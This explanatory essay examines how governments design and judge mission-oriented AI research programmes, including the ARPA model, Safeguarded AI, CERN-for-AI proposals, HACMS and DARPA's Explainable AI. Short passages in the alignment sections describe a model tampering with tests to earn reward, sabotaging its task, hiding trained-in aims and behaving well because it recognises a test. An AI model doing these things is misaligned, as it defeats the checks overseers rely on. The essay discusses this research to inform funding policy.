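# Government mission programmes for frontier AI: design, funding, assessment and the steering of safety research

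## What a mission-oriented research programme is

In a mission-oriented research programme, a government funds research to reach a stated goal by a stated date. Once the goal is set, staff at the funding body look for researchers who can help reach it, follow their work closely and stop funding projects that are not making progress. The usual example is Apollo, the American programme of the 1960s that set out to land a person on the Moon and bring him home before the decade ended. Governments have used the same approach for defence and energy, and several now use it for artificial intelligence (AI), some to speed up science or industry and others to make AI safer.

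Governments have funded AI this way before. In 1983 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its Strategic Computing Initiative, an attempt to build machine intelligence for the armed forces. Its goals included a self-driving vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. DARPA set the goals in advance, and universities and companies did the research.

### How it differs from grants and subsidies

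Most public funding for science works differently from a mission programme. In an investigator-led grant, the researcher proposes the question, other scientists judge the proposal, and the funder largely leaves the researcher alone. Grants of this kind from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council partly funded Geoffrey Hinton's decades of work at the University of Toronto on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models. A general research subsidy gives the government even less say over what is studied. A UK company that trains language models can claim tax relief on part of its research spending, including staff, data and cloud computing, and the relief is the same whether the company is trying to make the model more capable or harder to misuse.

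Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, classify funders by who comes up with the idea and who controls the project after it is funded. In some programmes of the US National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the researcher does both. The Gates Foundation asks for proposals on a problem it has chosen, then lets the researcher explore. Venture capitalists take ideas from outside and are deeply involved in carrying them out. An agency like DARPA chooses the problem and keeps some control over the project.

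That control has a drawback. Azoulay and two other economists had earlier studied biomedical scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity, pays to follow their own ideas. These scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified ones on NIH grants with aims fixed in advance. *Funding Breakthrough Research* replies that a mission agency moves the freedom to explore from the researcher to the official who runs the programme. This seems a fair answer, but it means the programme's success depends heavily on the agency finding very good officials.

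### Why governments pay

The standard economic case for public research money is that a firm cannot capture all the benefit of its discoveries. Competitors copy them and other people build on them, so firms spend less on research than would be good for society. Azoulay and colleagues point out that firms can also underinvest at a later stage, when a technology works in the laboratory but nobody will pay to develop it further. A new energy device often needs a great deal of capital and faces established competitors as soon as it reaches the market. In defence, security is a public good that no single firm has reason to pay for, and secrecy rules may stop a firm from selling its invention elsewhere.

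This argument supports government spending on more research but not on any particular kind, so a tax credit would satisfy it about as well as a mission. The second argument is about the direction of research. In *Mission-oriented innovation policies*, the economist Mariana Mazzucato objects to the idea that the state should only repair markets that have failed. She argues that innovation has a direction as well as a rate, and that bodies such as DARPA and the NIH did their best-known work by choosing what to fund. She is therefore unenthusiastic about untargeted measures such as the "patent box", a lower tax rate on profits from patents, which she says has had little effect on how much extra research firms do.

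For AI, the second argument matters more. Companies already spend heavily on making their models more capable because they can sell the result, and a government worried about safety mostly objects to where the money goes. The first argument still applies to safety work, because a company that learns how to stop its models from deceiving people pays for all the research, while its rivals and the public share the benefit. Critics of missions mainly object that officials may choose the direction badly, and neither argument rules that out.

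### What counts as a mission

Mazzucato did much to bring missions back into fashion. Mazzucato (2018), in *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union*, a report that the European Commission invited her to write, gives five criteria for choosing one:

1. A mission should be bold and should matter to a large part of the public.
2. It should have a clear direction, with a time limit and a target that is either a number or a plain yes or no.
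3. It should be ambitious but realistic: hard enough that researchers would not otherwise attempt it, yet feasible, at least in theory, in the time allowed.
4. It should bring together different disciplines, industries and kinds of organisation, and draw companies into investing where they would not have invested.
5. It should leave several routes to the goal open, and the funder should expect some of them to fail.

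The third and fourth criteria both rest on additionality, meaning the part of a programme's results that would not have happened without it.

A mission in this sense is narrower than a "challenge" and wider than a project. Clean oceans are a challenge, while Mazzucato's example of a mission is to cut the plastic entering the sea by 90 per cent and collect more than half of what is already there, within about five to ten years. "Make AI safe" is also a challenge, and someone has to turn it into a goal that people can check before it can guide a programme. Mazzucato's criteria for missions are advice, drawn from case studies such as Apollo and from discussions with interested groups. She did not compare missions that met the criteria with missions that did not.

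The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that studies its members' policies, has a more demanding definition. Its *Tackling Policy Challenges Through Public Sector Innovation* describes mission-oriented policy as a co-ordinated package of measures, including regulation, that runs from research to the market and has defined objectives and a deadline. This excludes single prizes and general applied research. Read strictly, it would also rule out most of what governments do in AI, where an agency typically funds research without accompanying regulation. But the OECD's typology also counts targeted schemes run by one agency as a type of mission. That looser sense is more useful here. Under it, a mission-oriented programme is public research with a stated, time-bound goal and staff who choose, manage and stop projects in pursuit of that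 goal.

### Technical missions and social missions

*Governing varieties of mission-oriented innovation policies* (Wittmann, Hufnagl and colleagues, 2021) refers to an established division between "accelerator" missions, which speed up a technology, and "transformer" missions, which try to change a whole system. The Moon landing roughly fits the first type. It was mainly a technical feat that a small group of experts could define and one agency could run, and anyone could see whether it had happened. Germany's *Energiewende*, the country's move away from nuclear power and fossil fuels, is closer to the second. It involves steelmakers and households as well as power companies, and no single ministry has all the powers it needs.

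Most AI programmes are of the technical kind. One body runs each programme, and the goal is something a machine should do or a property it should have. Japan's Moonshot programme is the partial exception. The OECD lists it among the broad national frameworks, but a single agency manages its goal for AI and robots. Mazzucato accepts that a purely technological mission may suit an innovation agency, but she asks the European Union to aim at social results.

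AI safety programmes differ from the technical pattern, however, in that their results need to spread beyond the participants. Mazzucato draws on a comparison of old and new missions by the innovation researchers Luc Soete and Anthony Arundel. Spreading results mattered little in the old defence, nuclear and aerospace projects, and sponsors sometimes discouraged it, but it is a central aim of the newer environmental ones. The AI systems that most need to be safer belong to private companies, so a safety programme achieves little if its results stay among its grant-holders. Even if it is organised as simply as a Moon landing, it can face the same difficulty as an energy transition in getting its results adopted.

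### How governments run missions, and why they now want results

The OECD's *Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies for Net Zero* breaks a mission into three parts: an agreed set of objectives, an arrangement for coordinating the plans of different public bodies, and a mix of measures to carry out those plans. Governments already have each of these, but on this account they make a mission only when they are connected, so that information from the projects reaches the people who set the objectives. Many missions start from a broad problem and then spend much of their effort agreeing on specific objectives with companies and researchers.

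Who should lead a mission depends on the problem and the country. A prime minister's office can make ministries co-operate, but the ministries may lose interest in a plan that isn't theirs. A ministry controls a budget but may struggle to get commitment from other ministries. An agency has expertise and is more likely to survive an election, but the OECD warns that agencies that have only handed out money through calls for proposals need new skills and a different culture to lead a mission.

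The same account describes a failure it calls the "STI trap", after science, technology and innovation. The OECD studied about 100 missions to cut greenhouse gas emissions and found that research and innovation authorities led most of them, drew almost entirely on research budgets and concentrated on new technology. These authorities had little control over regulation or behaviour, which often determine whether anyone uses the technology. Single-agency AI programmes avoid much of the difficulty of co-ordinating ministries, but they are exposed to this trap because an agency that funds research usually cannot require a company to adopt the results.

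Missions spread quickly from the late 2010s, but governments have since become impatient with them. The OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies* counted 241 active missions in September 2025, down from 261 in 2024, because, it says, some early missions had finished. It attributes the impatience to governments' turn towards competitiveness, defence and "strategic autonomy" (less dependence on other countries), growing public debt, some missions promising too much, and the slow arrival of visible results. The OECD replies that most missions are only five or six years old, so it is too early to judge them. That is reasonable, although it wrote the book with people who manage and study missions, and they have an interest in more time.

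AI is one of the priorities governments have turned towards. The OECD notes that focused, time-limited initiatives are appearing in defence, industrial policy and emerging technologies, though they are often not called missions. An AI programme that promises faster science or a stronger industry fits these priorities well, but one that promises fewer accidents probably finds it harder to win support, because its success consists largely of things that do not happen.

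### Capability, safety and alignment

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Capability research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Examples include training a model on more data so that it answers harder questions and teaching it to work on a piece of software for hours without help.

Safety research is work whose main effect is to make serious harm less likely, whether from an accident, misuse or a system that pursues aims nobody intended. Examples include testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, training it to refuse, and building a monitor that detects when an AI agent opens files it has no legitimate reason to open. Some safety researchers use formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that software or hardware meets a written specification. The UK's Safeguarded AI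 programme builds on this method.

Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Suppose a company trains a model to write programs and rewards it each time a program passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to tamper with the tests, which earns the same reward. Alignment researchers look for training methods that lead the model to write good programs and for ways to tell which of the two behaviours it has learned. Alignment problems, such as a model deceiving an honest user, differ from misuse problems, such as a model following a poisoner's instructions.

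Capability and safety are hard to separate in practice, because a model that follows instructions better is safer in some ways and also easier to sell. The definitions therefore refer to a main effect.

### The ARPA model and the main AI programmes

Many governments that want a technical mission copy DARPA, which the US Department of Defense founded in 1958 as ARPA, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Azoulay and colleagues find four parts in this "ARPA model", mainly from DARPA and its younger counterpart for energy, ARPA-E. First, the organisation is flexible. The agency stands apart from the rest of its department, has few layers of management, and can hire outside civil service rules and write unusual contracts. Second, programme directors design the programmes themselves. These directors, whom DARPA calls programme managers, are technical experts who come for three to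 five years. A director at ARPA-E may spend up to 18 months talking to researchers and companies before proposing, say, a $30 million programme that pays ten teams $3 million each. Third, directors have discretion in selection and can choose a project even when outside reviewers prefer another. Fourth, directors manage projects actively. They review progress every quarter, change budgets and milestones, and cancel some projects that fall behind. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the parts work best together, since someone free to pick risky projects also needs the power to stop them, but they say that researchers have yet to explore this.

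The table lists the main AI programmes. The Alignment Project fits the mission-oriented model least closely, since it funds work on a range of research problems and has no single target.

| Programme | Country | Body | Goal | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing Initiative | United States | DARPA | Machine intelligence for military use | 1983 |
| Explainable AI | United States | DARPA | AI systems whose decisions their users can understand | 2017 |
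| Moonshot Goal 3 | Japan | Cabinet Office, through the Japan Science and Technology Agency | Robots that learn by themselves and act alongside people, by 2050 | 2020 |
| Safeguarded AI | United Kingdom | Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Mathematical guarantees that AI systems are safe in critical uses | 2024 |
| Alignment Project | United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Methods for keeping advanced AI systems aligned | 2025 |
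| Genesis Mission | United States | Department of Energy | Doubling the productivity of US science within a decade by means of AI | 2025 |

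## Deciding whether an AI problem suits a mission programme

A government has to decide whether a problem suits a mission programme before it hires programme directors and sets a deadline. Grants and tax credits take less effort to set up, and for many problems they work as well. Azoulay and colleagues call problems that suit the ARPA model "ARPA-ble" and give three conditions. The research has to serve a mission with measurable goals, the technology has to be young, and something has to be stopping private firms from bringing it into everyday use.

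### The three conditions

On this account, a mission has to break down into quantified goals and sub-goals, with some way to track progress, so that a programme director can decide which projects to extend and which to stop. Basic research such as particle physics does not meet this requirement because scientists do it without a practical end in view. Some research with a clear purpose does not meet it either. The US BRAIN Initiative aims to revolutionise our understanding of the human brain, but Azoulay and colleagues doubt that it suits the ARPA model because nobody can measure that understanding in practice.

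Azoulay and colleagues think DARPA owes its success more to its clear mission than to having a single customer, the US military, which some observers credit. The armed forces now buy only a small share of the world's computers and microprocessors, yet DARPA still has to influence how companies design them. A government concerned about AI safety is in much the same position, because it buys few of the models it wants to make safer.

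The condition about young technology rests on the S-curve, an idea that the management consultant Richard Foster set out in the 1980s. The curve plots a technology's performance against the research effort people have put into it. At the start, when the technology is little more than a promising concept, a lot of effort brings small improvements. In the middle, each unit of effort brings the most. Towards the top, performance nears a limit and improvement slows, until someone makes a breakthrough that starts a new curve. Azoulay and colleagues give no equation, but a common one for a curve of this shape is the logistic:

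P = L / (1 + e^(−k(E − E₀)))

Here P is performance, E is total effort so far, L is the limit, k sets how steep the curve is, and E₀ is the effort needed to reach half the limit. The improvement from a little more effort is proportional to P × (1 − P/L). A technology therefore improves about five times as fast per unit of effort at half of its limit as it does at 5 per cent or 95 per cent. An investor who wants a return next year has reason to avoid both ends, but only the technology at 5 per cent has most of its improvement still to come. Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model works best at that early stage.

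People can draw the whole curve only in hindsight. It starts flat whether or not the technology will eventually take off, so a programme director who calls a field "nascent" is betting that it will.

Frictions are whatever keeps a firm from taking a working idea to market. The energy and defence industries have many. Azoulay and colleagues contrast energy with pharmaceuticals, where a start-up can take a new drug through early clinical trials and then sell itself to a large company that completes the drug's development. A mission agency has less to add where a path like that already works.

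Four researchers drew this checklist of conditions mainly from two agencies, DARPA and ARPA-E, and all four had worked on an official review of ARPA-E. They concede that good evidence on when the ARPA model succeeds "remains elusive". Nobody has compared how programmes fared on problems that meet the conditions with how they fared on problems that don't. A problem that fails one condition may still deserve a programme, but a government should be able to explain why.

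### ARIA's three criteria

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) uses a shorter list. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for the ARIA programme she directs, gives it as follows. A programme should seek a scientific or technical capability that:

1. changes people's view of what is possible or valuable;
2. could bring about very large social and economic returns;
3. is unlikely to come about without ARIA's intervention.

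Almost any AI proposal can claim very large returns, so that criterion does little to separate good candidates from bad ones. The last criterion, additionality, is the most useful for telling them apart. The US Congress wrote a similar criterion into law when it created ARPA-E, which is meant to work in areas that industry is unlikely to enter because of technical and financial uncertainty.

ARIA's additionality criterion overlaps with the condition about frictions, but a problem can meet one and fail the other. Frictions explain why a firm might not do the work. Additionality also depends on whether a foundation, another government or, later, the firm itself would fund it. A charity may already be paying for research that no company will fund. Timing matters especially in AI, because work that looked unprofitable when a director designed a programme can become a product before the grants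 run out. ARIA moved £18 million away from fine-tuning AI models when frontier AI advanced faster than it had expected.

### Four problems compared

The table applies both lists to four problems. The judgements are rough, and each row covers work that varies a good deal.

| Problem | Measurable sub-goals? | Place on the S-curve | What holds firms back | Unlikely without public money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
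| Training larger frontier models | Yes: test scores, cost per task | The steep middle, where more spending still buys large gains | Very little, since firms can sell the result | No, unless a country wants its own supplier |
| Alignment and interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) | In part: researchers can score the detection of known faults but not alignment as a whole | Early for interpretability, later for training models to follow instructions | Rivals share the benefit, and few customers pay for evidence that a model is unsafe | In part: firms fund what helps them sell, and have less reason to fund independent checks |
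| AI-assisted formal verification | Yes: the size and type of system proved correct, and the cost of the proof | Early for large systems and for systems with physical parts | Proofs are expensive, and nobody can easily charge for shared tools | Probably, for open tools; less so for AI that proves theorems |
| Defence against AI-enabled cyber or biological attack | Yes: attacks blocked, days taken to detect an outbreak | Mixed | Security is a public good, and many likely victims cannot pay | Yes for biology and for poor organisations; no for products that banks already buy |

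Formal verification fits a mission programme best because the technology exists, few people have explored it at scale, and it has much room to improve. Ammann argues that AI agents now write software far faster than people can check it. Mathematicians and engineers already know how to prove small systems correct. An earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, put verified components into real machines, including a manned helicopter, and the components held up when hired attackers tried to break in. But the labour of writing a proof has risen steeply with the size of the system. Ammann is betting that AI agents can do that labour while a small, trusted program checks the result, so that nobody has to trust the AI.

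Additionality is the weaker part of Ammann's case. She states ARIA's additionality criterion but doesn't argue in detail that the programme meets it. Companies already train AI to prove theorems, and her own reading list includes a theorem-proving model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. ARIA has a stronger case for funding shared tools, such as a common language for describing physical systems and a database for storing proofs, which it expects researchers to publish openly by default.

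Defence against cyber-attacks and defence against biological attacks are separate problems. Banks buy cyber-security, and companies compete to sell it to them. A small hospital or a water company faces the same attackers with much less money. Progress in cyber-security is easy to measure, as DARPA showed in its AI Cyber Challenge, where competitors' systems had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In biology the market is even smaller, because hardly anyone pays for pandemic defences between pandemics. The United States set up a separate agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, to support such work, and Azoulay and colleagues count it among the agencies that DARPA inspired.

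However, defence may need wider use of existing fixes more than it needs new research. Many attackers get in through flaws that could already be repaired, because nobody has installed the fix. John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt, two former DARPA programme managers, make this point more generally in an essay summarised in the Good Science Project's *It's a DARPA-filled Week*. They think the United States has been too quick to create new ARPAs and that its real advantage was its ability to adopt and spread inventions. A grant for upgrades would probably help a hospital running old software more than a research programme would.

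### What companies already spend on frontier models

Training larger models does well on measurement, since developers publish scores for every release, but badly on every other criterion. It does worst on additionality because companies already invest so heavily. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the Financial Times had added up the capital spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta after their first-quarter results. The total was about $725 billion for the year, up 77 per cent on 2025. DARPA's budget for outside research was about $3 billion a year when Azoulay and colleagues wrote, which equals about a day and a half of the four companies' planned spending.

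The figure overstates what companies spend on training, because much of the money goes on data centres that run finished models for customers or that the owners rent to other firms. Even if only a tenth went on training, that would be more than $70 billion a year. An extra $1 billion from a government would hardly change when the next model arrived, and it might pay for something a company had already budgeted for.

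Large private spending on frontier models does not by itself rule out public spending, because firms spend on the models they expect to sell. A government could reasonably pay for a kind of model that firms neglect, or for model research that they have no reason to publish. Anyone proposing public spending on frontier models therefore has to explain what the government would do differently. Supporters of a state laboratory usually answer that it would be safer.

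### Can anyone measure alignment?

The case for public funding of alignment research is fairly strong, because a company's rivals share the benefit of its safety research, and a company has little reason to pay outsiders to look for faults that would delay a launch. Eesley's World Economic Forum commentary, *Why leading on AI innovation means thinking beyond 'market freedom'*, lists safety research and the auditing of frontier models among the areas where no settled institutions yet connect public research with industry.

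The objection is that alignment looks a lot like the BRAIN Initiative. If a ministry set the goal of "aligned AI by 2030", no programme director could say in 2028 whether the work was half done or which project had brought the goal closer. Researchers do not agree on what a fully aligned system would be, and they have no scale for measuring current ones. On a strict reading, alignment fails the condition about measurable goals and should be funded through investigator-led grants.

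The best reply is that DARPA would fail on that reading too. Its mission is to advance technologies that could be critical to national security, which is no easier to measure than understanding of the brain. Azoulay and colleagues still treat DARPA as the model because the individual programmes under that mission have targets. An alignment programme can also have targets, such as how often a monitor catches a model sabotaging its task, or how often auditors find a hidden aim that another team has trained into a model. An interpretability team can use a model's internal workings to predict how it will behave on new questions, then check the predictions.

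Measurable sub-goals help, but brain research has them too, since scientists can count the cell types they have mapped. A problem is a better candidate for a mission programme when progress on the sub-goals closely tracks progress on the goal itself. If a battery programme aims for a certain cost per kilowatt-hour, its target is more or less what the buyer wants. The connection is looser in alignment. A model may behave well on a test because it has recognised the test, and an aim that researchers planted recently may be easier to find than one that emerged over months of training. An alignment programme could therefore meet all its targets and leave its director unsure how much safer the next generation of models will be.

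Only part of alignment research therefore suits a mission programme. Monitoring, testing and the kind of interpretability that makes checkable predictions can go into one. Theoretical work, such as research on how people could supervise a system more capable than they are, is probably better funded by grants until someone finds a way to score it. The UK's Alignment Project has no single target and is already close to a grant scheme, which seems sensible given the state of the field.

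### A CERN for AI

European governments pool their money at CERN for particle-physics machines that none of them would build alone. The psychologist Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in the *New York Times* in 2017. In its *Moonshot proposal*, euRobotics later asked for about €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029, or roughly €16.7 billion a year, which it calculated to be 12 times CERN's annual budget. In July 2024, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a similar way (The Next Web, 2024).

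The International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, then estimated the cost in *CERN for AI* at €30–35 billion over three years, mainly for computing power that could compete with the leading companies'. In *Building CERN for AI*, published under its newer name, the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank proposed setting up the project as a Joint Undertaking, a kind of partnership that EU law already allows, with tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology.

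The safety argument for the laboratory is that trustworthy AI would be its core mission, which it would pursue through several research routes at once. The Centre for Future Generations adds in *Frontier AI Initiative* that a public body might do this better, because commercial laboratories are under pressure to "release or perish", while a non-profit laboratory could spend years on an approach that might not work. This is a real argument for additionality, and a much better one than the claim that Europe needs a bigger model.

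But the same think tank puts the laboratory under pressure to hurry. Pataki and Reddel warn in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that catching up will cost more the longer Europe waits. A laboratory that has to catch up with American companies and also solve trustworthy AI has two missions, and the first is much easier to measure, so its directors would be constantly tempted to show politicians a rising test score. The laboratory would also add a competitor to the race that worries people who work on safety.

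Another objection is that the proposed budget, roughly €10–12 billion a year, may be too small. OpenAI alone was trying to raise at least $30 billion in one funding round in September 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Reuters. A laboratory on the proposed budget might afford excellent safety research and still fall behind on the frontier models it was supposed to study. CERN, which has no commercial rivals and nothing to sell, is also an awkward comparison for a mission programme, since Azoulay and colleagues use high-energy physics as their example of research that the ARPA model does not suit.

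Supporters can defend the plan on grounds of independence instead. In December 2026, von der Leyen argued that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies and that Europe should invest where dependence was riskiest (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). DARPA's history offers a precedent. In 1987, when American chipmakers were about to buy most of their equipment from Japan, 14 of them formed a joint venture called SEMATECH, and the US government matched their money with $100 million a year for five years through DARPA. Chip manufacturing was not a young technology, but the government thought that losing the industry would weaken the country's defence. If independence is the aim, the plan should be compared with what Europe would otherwise have, more than with American spending. This is a respectable argument for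 industrial policy, but it gives little reason to expect safer AI, because a European model can be as unsafe as any other.

Europe's effort so far has three parts, none of which is the laboratory originally proposed. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Von der Leyen called the arrangement "akin to a CERN for AI", according to Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development*. The call for bids opened in 2026 and closed on 12 November. It offered up to €10 billion of EU and national money for up to seven sites, as ITPro reported in *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027. The centres will rent or lend computing power to businesses, universities and public bodies, but will have no research mission of their own.

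The Commission also ran a competition, announced in *Turning strategy into action* (2026), to train a single large model. *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The consortium will build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in all 24 official EU languages. The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of the EU's shared supercomputer capacity for a year. AI Central's *Sovereign Compute*, a commentator's newsletter, points out that with only one winner, the strategy has no fallback if that team fails. A mission that met Mazzucato's criteria would have allowed several approaches.

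The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven countries and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026, is the nearest thing to a CERN for AI. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a combination of public computing power and private investment. Libnanews, in *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, puts the total at more than €1 billion, including €800 million from private partners over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The governments are considering 100 million graphics-processor hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running day and night. AI Central reports that the French company Mistral has borrowed money for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 graphics processors. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the EFAI laboratory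 should open in the second quarter of 2027.

This smaller plan does better on the test than the larger ones. The laboratory will work on models that predict how physical scenes change, on new learning methods and on tools for scientists. Its founders chose work that is too big for a university team and too far from a product for many investors, which fits an early S-curve with frictions. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described the plans in February, when the purpose was likewise to fill a gap before commercial development. But neither account includes safety research among the aims. The earlier proposals had used it to distinguish the laboratory from a company's, and that argument was dropped before the launch.

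### A Manhattan Project for AI

The American proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its November 2024 annual report recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most kinds of thinking. The government would have given AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts and priority access to supplies. The commission gave no cost estimate. The original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, which is less than the four companies' capital spending over about two weeks.

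The commission was worried about China and said little about safety. A few months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued for a government programme on safety grounds in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that foreign spies would steal the most dangerous models, and that only a government could stop them. He also thought a country with a secure lead could slow down and make its systems safe. This second step is the weak point, because a government that had spent years racing a rival would have to trust its own estimate of the lead before slowing down.

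Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an open push for AI dominance would give rival governments that feared the project strong reasons to sabotage it. Secrecy might protect a project's models from theft, but it would also keep its safety research from the companies and countries that needed it. Whoever controlled the only laboratory with such a system would hold a great deal of power, and few outsiders would be able to check how they used it.

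The wartime project would have passed the test easily. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission only in 1938, no company had a reason to build a bomb, and anyone could tell whether it had exploded. Frontier AI, by contrast, is improving rapidly and has eager buyers, and people who work on it still disagree about what counts as artificial general intelligence.

The Genesis Mission is the closest the US government has come to a national project. The president's order creating it in November 2025 compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose is to apply AI to science, and it leaves companies to compete to build larger models. Eesley puts its funding at $293 million for more than 20 national challenges, and compares this with a proposal to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from $8.75 billion to $4 billion. The $293 million averages less than $15 million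 per challenge, about half the amount Azoulay and colleagues give as an example for a single ARPA-E programme.

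## Setting a goal that can be tested

After a government picks a problem, it has to decide what would count as solving it. Two battery programmes at ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, show how a programme director can turn a broad promise, such as clean transport, into a numerical target.

### From clean transport to dollars per kilowatt-hour

ARPA-E's legal duties include reducing American energy imports and greenhouse gas emissions, and cheaper electric cars would help with both. In 2010 the battery was the obstacle, because a lithium-ion system typically cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour of storage. ARPA-E set up the BEEST (Batteries for Electrical Energy Storage in Transportation) programme to lower that cost. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) report in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* that the agency asked for complete battery systems costing $250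 per kilowatt-hour or less. The systems also had to store more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and 300 watt-hours per litre. ARPA-E set aside $35 million and funded ten teams from companies, universities and national laboratories.

A medium-sized electric car might have a 60 kilowatt-hour battery, which would have cost $48,000 to $72,000 at 2010 prices. A battery that met the BEEST targets would cost at most $15,000, weigh less than 300 kilograms and take up less space than an oil drum. The targets therefore describe a battery a car maker could use, and they leave the choice of chemistry to the applicants. Azoulay and colleagues cite the term "right-to-left" for this way of planning, in which the director starts with the technology people want and works back to the research it needs.

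ARPA-E's GRIDS programme, also from 2010, funded batteries and other devices that store electricity for the power grid. Applicants could get money only if they projected a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, which Azoulay and colleagues describe as low enough to transform the electricity industry. The figure then became the industry's usual benchmark, and by 2017 the trade press had reported that the battery company Eos had got below it.

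A cost projection is a weak entry test because applicants have not yet built what they are pricing and have an incentive to be optimistic. The benchmark gave companies that never received a grant a figure to aim at, at no cost to ARPA-E, though its popularity does not show that GRIDS made storage cheaper. A good safety target could also guide companies outside the programme, which will be most of those that need to meet it.

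### HACMS: paying people to break in

Security is harder to measure than the cost of a battery. DARPA measured it in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme by hiring professional attackers. The programme tested whether vehicles would be much harder to hack if engineers built their software with formal methods, mathematical techniques that include formal verification. The vehicles included a small quadcopter drone and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

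DARPA first measured how vulnerable the vehicles were to attack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the attackers, known as the red team, spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one demonstration they connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control themselves.

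The programme then ran in three 18-month phases. At the end of each, the red team checked whether the vehicles still worked properly and how hard they were to attack. In the first phase, researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in languages that prevent the memory errors hackers commonly exploit. They proved that the quadcopter would discard any message without valid credentials and would eventually act on every valid message that reached it. The second proof ruled out a drone that was secure only because it ignored all messages. After another six weeks with full access to the code, the red team could not break in by radio.

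DARPA made the test harder in the second phase. Few engineers can replace all the software in a real vehicle, so the researchers added an ordinary, unverified camera program to the quadcopter. They separated it from the critical software with seL4, a small operating-system core that its designers had proved correct. The red team then received full control of the camera program's side of the computer. During a flight, they destroyed the camera program but could not affect how the quadcopter flew. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

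This is strong evidence because the red team attacked the same kinds of vehicle for the same length of time before and after the work. But DARPA assumed that the hardware was sound and excluded attacks by anyone with physical access to the vehicle, and an enemy could still jam the radio. The finding that nobody broke in for six weeks also depends on how good the attackers were. The account comes partly from people at DARPA, who had reason to present it favourably.

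DARPA also kept its goal small enough to reach. The seL4 core has only about 10,000 lines of code, and its designers needed about two person-years to design and write it, then another 11 to prove it correct. Verifying every program on a helicopter would have been infeasible, so the researchers verified the parts that could keep an attack on the rest from spreading. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has since used HACMS as a model.

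### Explainable AI: asking what users understood

DARPA launched its Explainable AI programme in May 2017 as a four-year effort to create AI systems whose decisions people could understand and "appropriately trust". Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give the example of an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity to investigate. The software often raises false alarms, so the analyst needs to know why it picked a particular case.

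Gunning and Aha insist on experiments with people because a team could otherwise have claimed success by showing the analyst everything that happened inside the model. Designers of early AI systems had tried something similar by displaying each step of a system's reasoning, but users still had not understood enough. A group of psychologists drew up measures for the 11 teams building systems, covering whether users liked the explanation, could predict what the system would do, did their task better, and trusted the system when they should.

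The experiments compared four groups of users. Three used the system with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and the fourth used a good conventional AI system that could not provide explanations. The partial explanations helped researchers find out which part of an explanation was having an effect. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator, though in the first phase the teams chose their own test problems and ran their own experiments.

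DARPA's summary of the results, Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reports about 12,700 participants. A researcher guided around 1,900 of them, and the rest worked alone, often online. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, but the effort of reading them could also make people perform worse.

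In one study, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare gave radiologists examples chosen to show why an algorithm had or had not diagnosed a collapsed lung. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition. They had learned how the algorithm behaved, which is what DARPA wanted. A hospital that measured only the radiologists' diagnoses might have missed that learning.

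The programme's main weakness was that it had measures but, as far as Gunning and Aha describe it, no pass mark, so nobody could point to a figure that showed it had reached its goal. Each team also worked on its own problem, which made it hard to tell which approach worked best. DARPA still learned a good deal about when explanations help, and much more than it would have learned by only asking users whether they liked them.

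### The Fifth Generation project: choosing the route first

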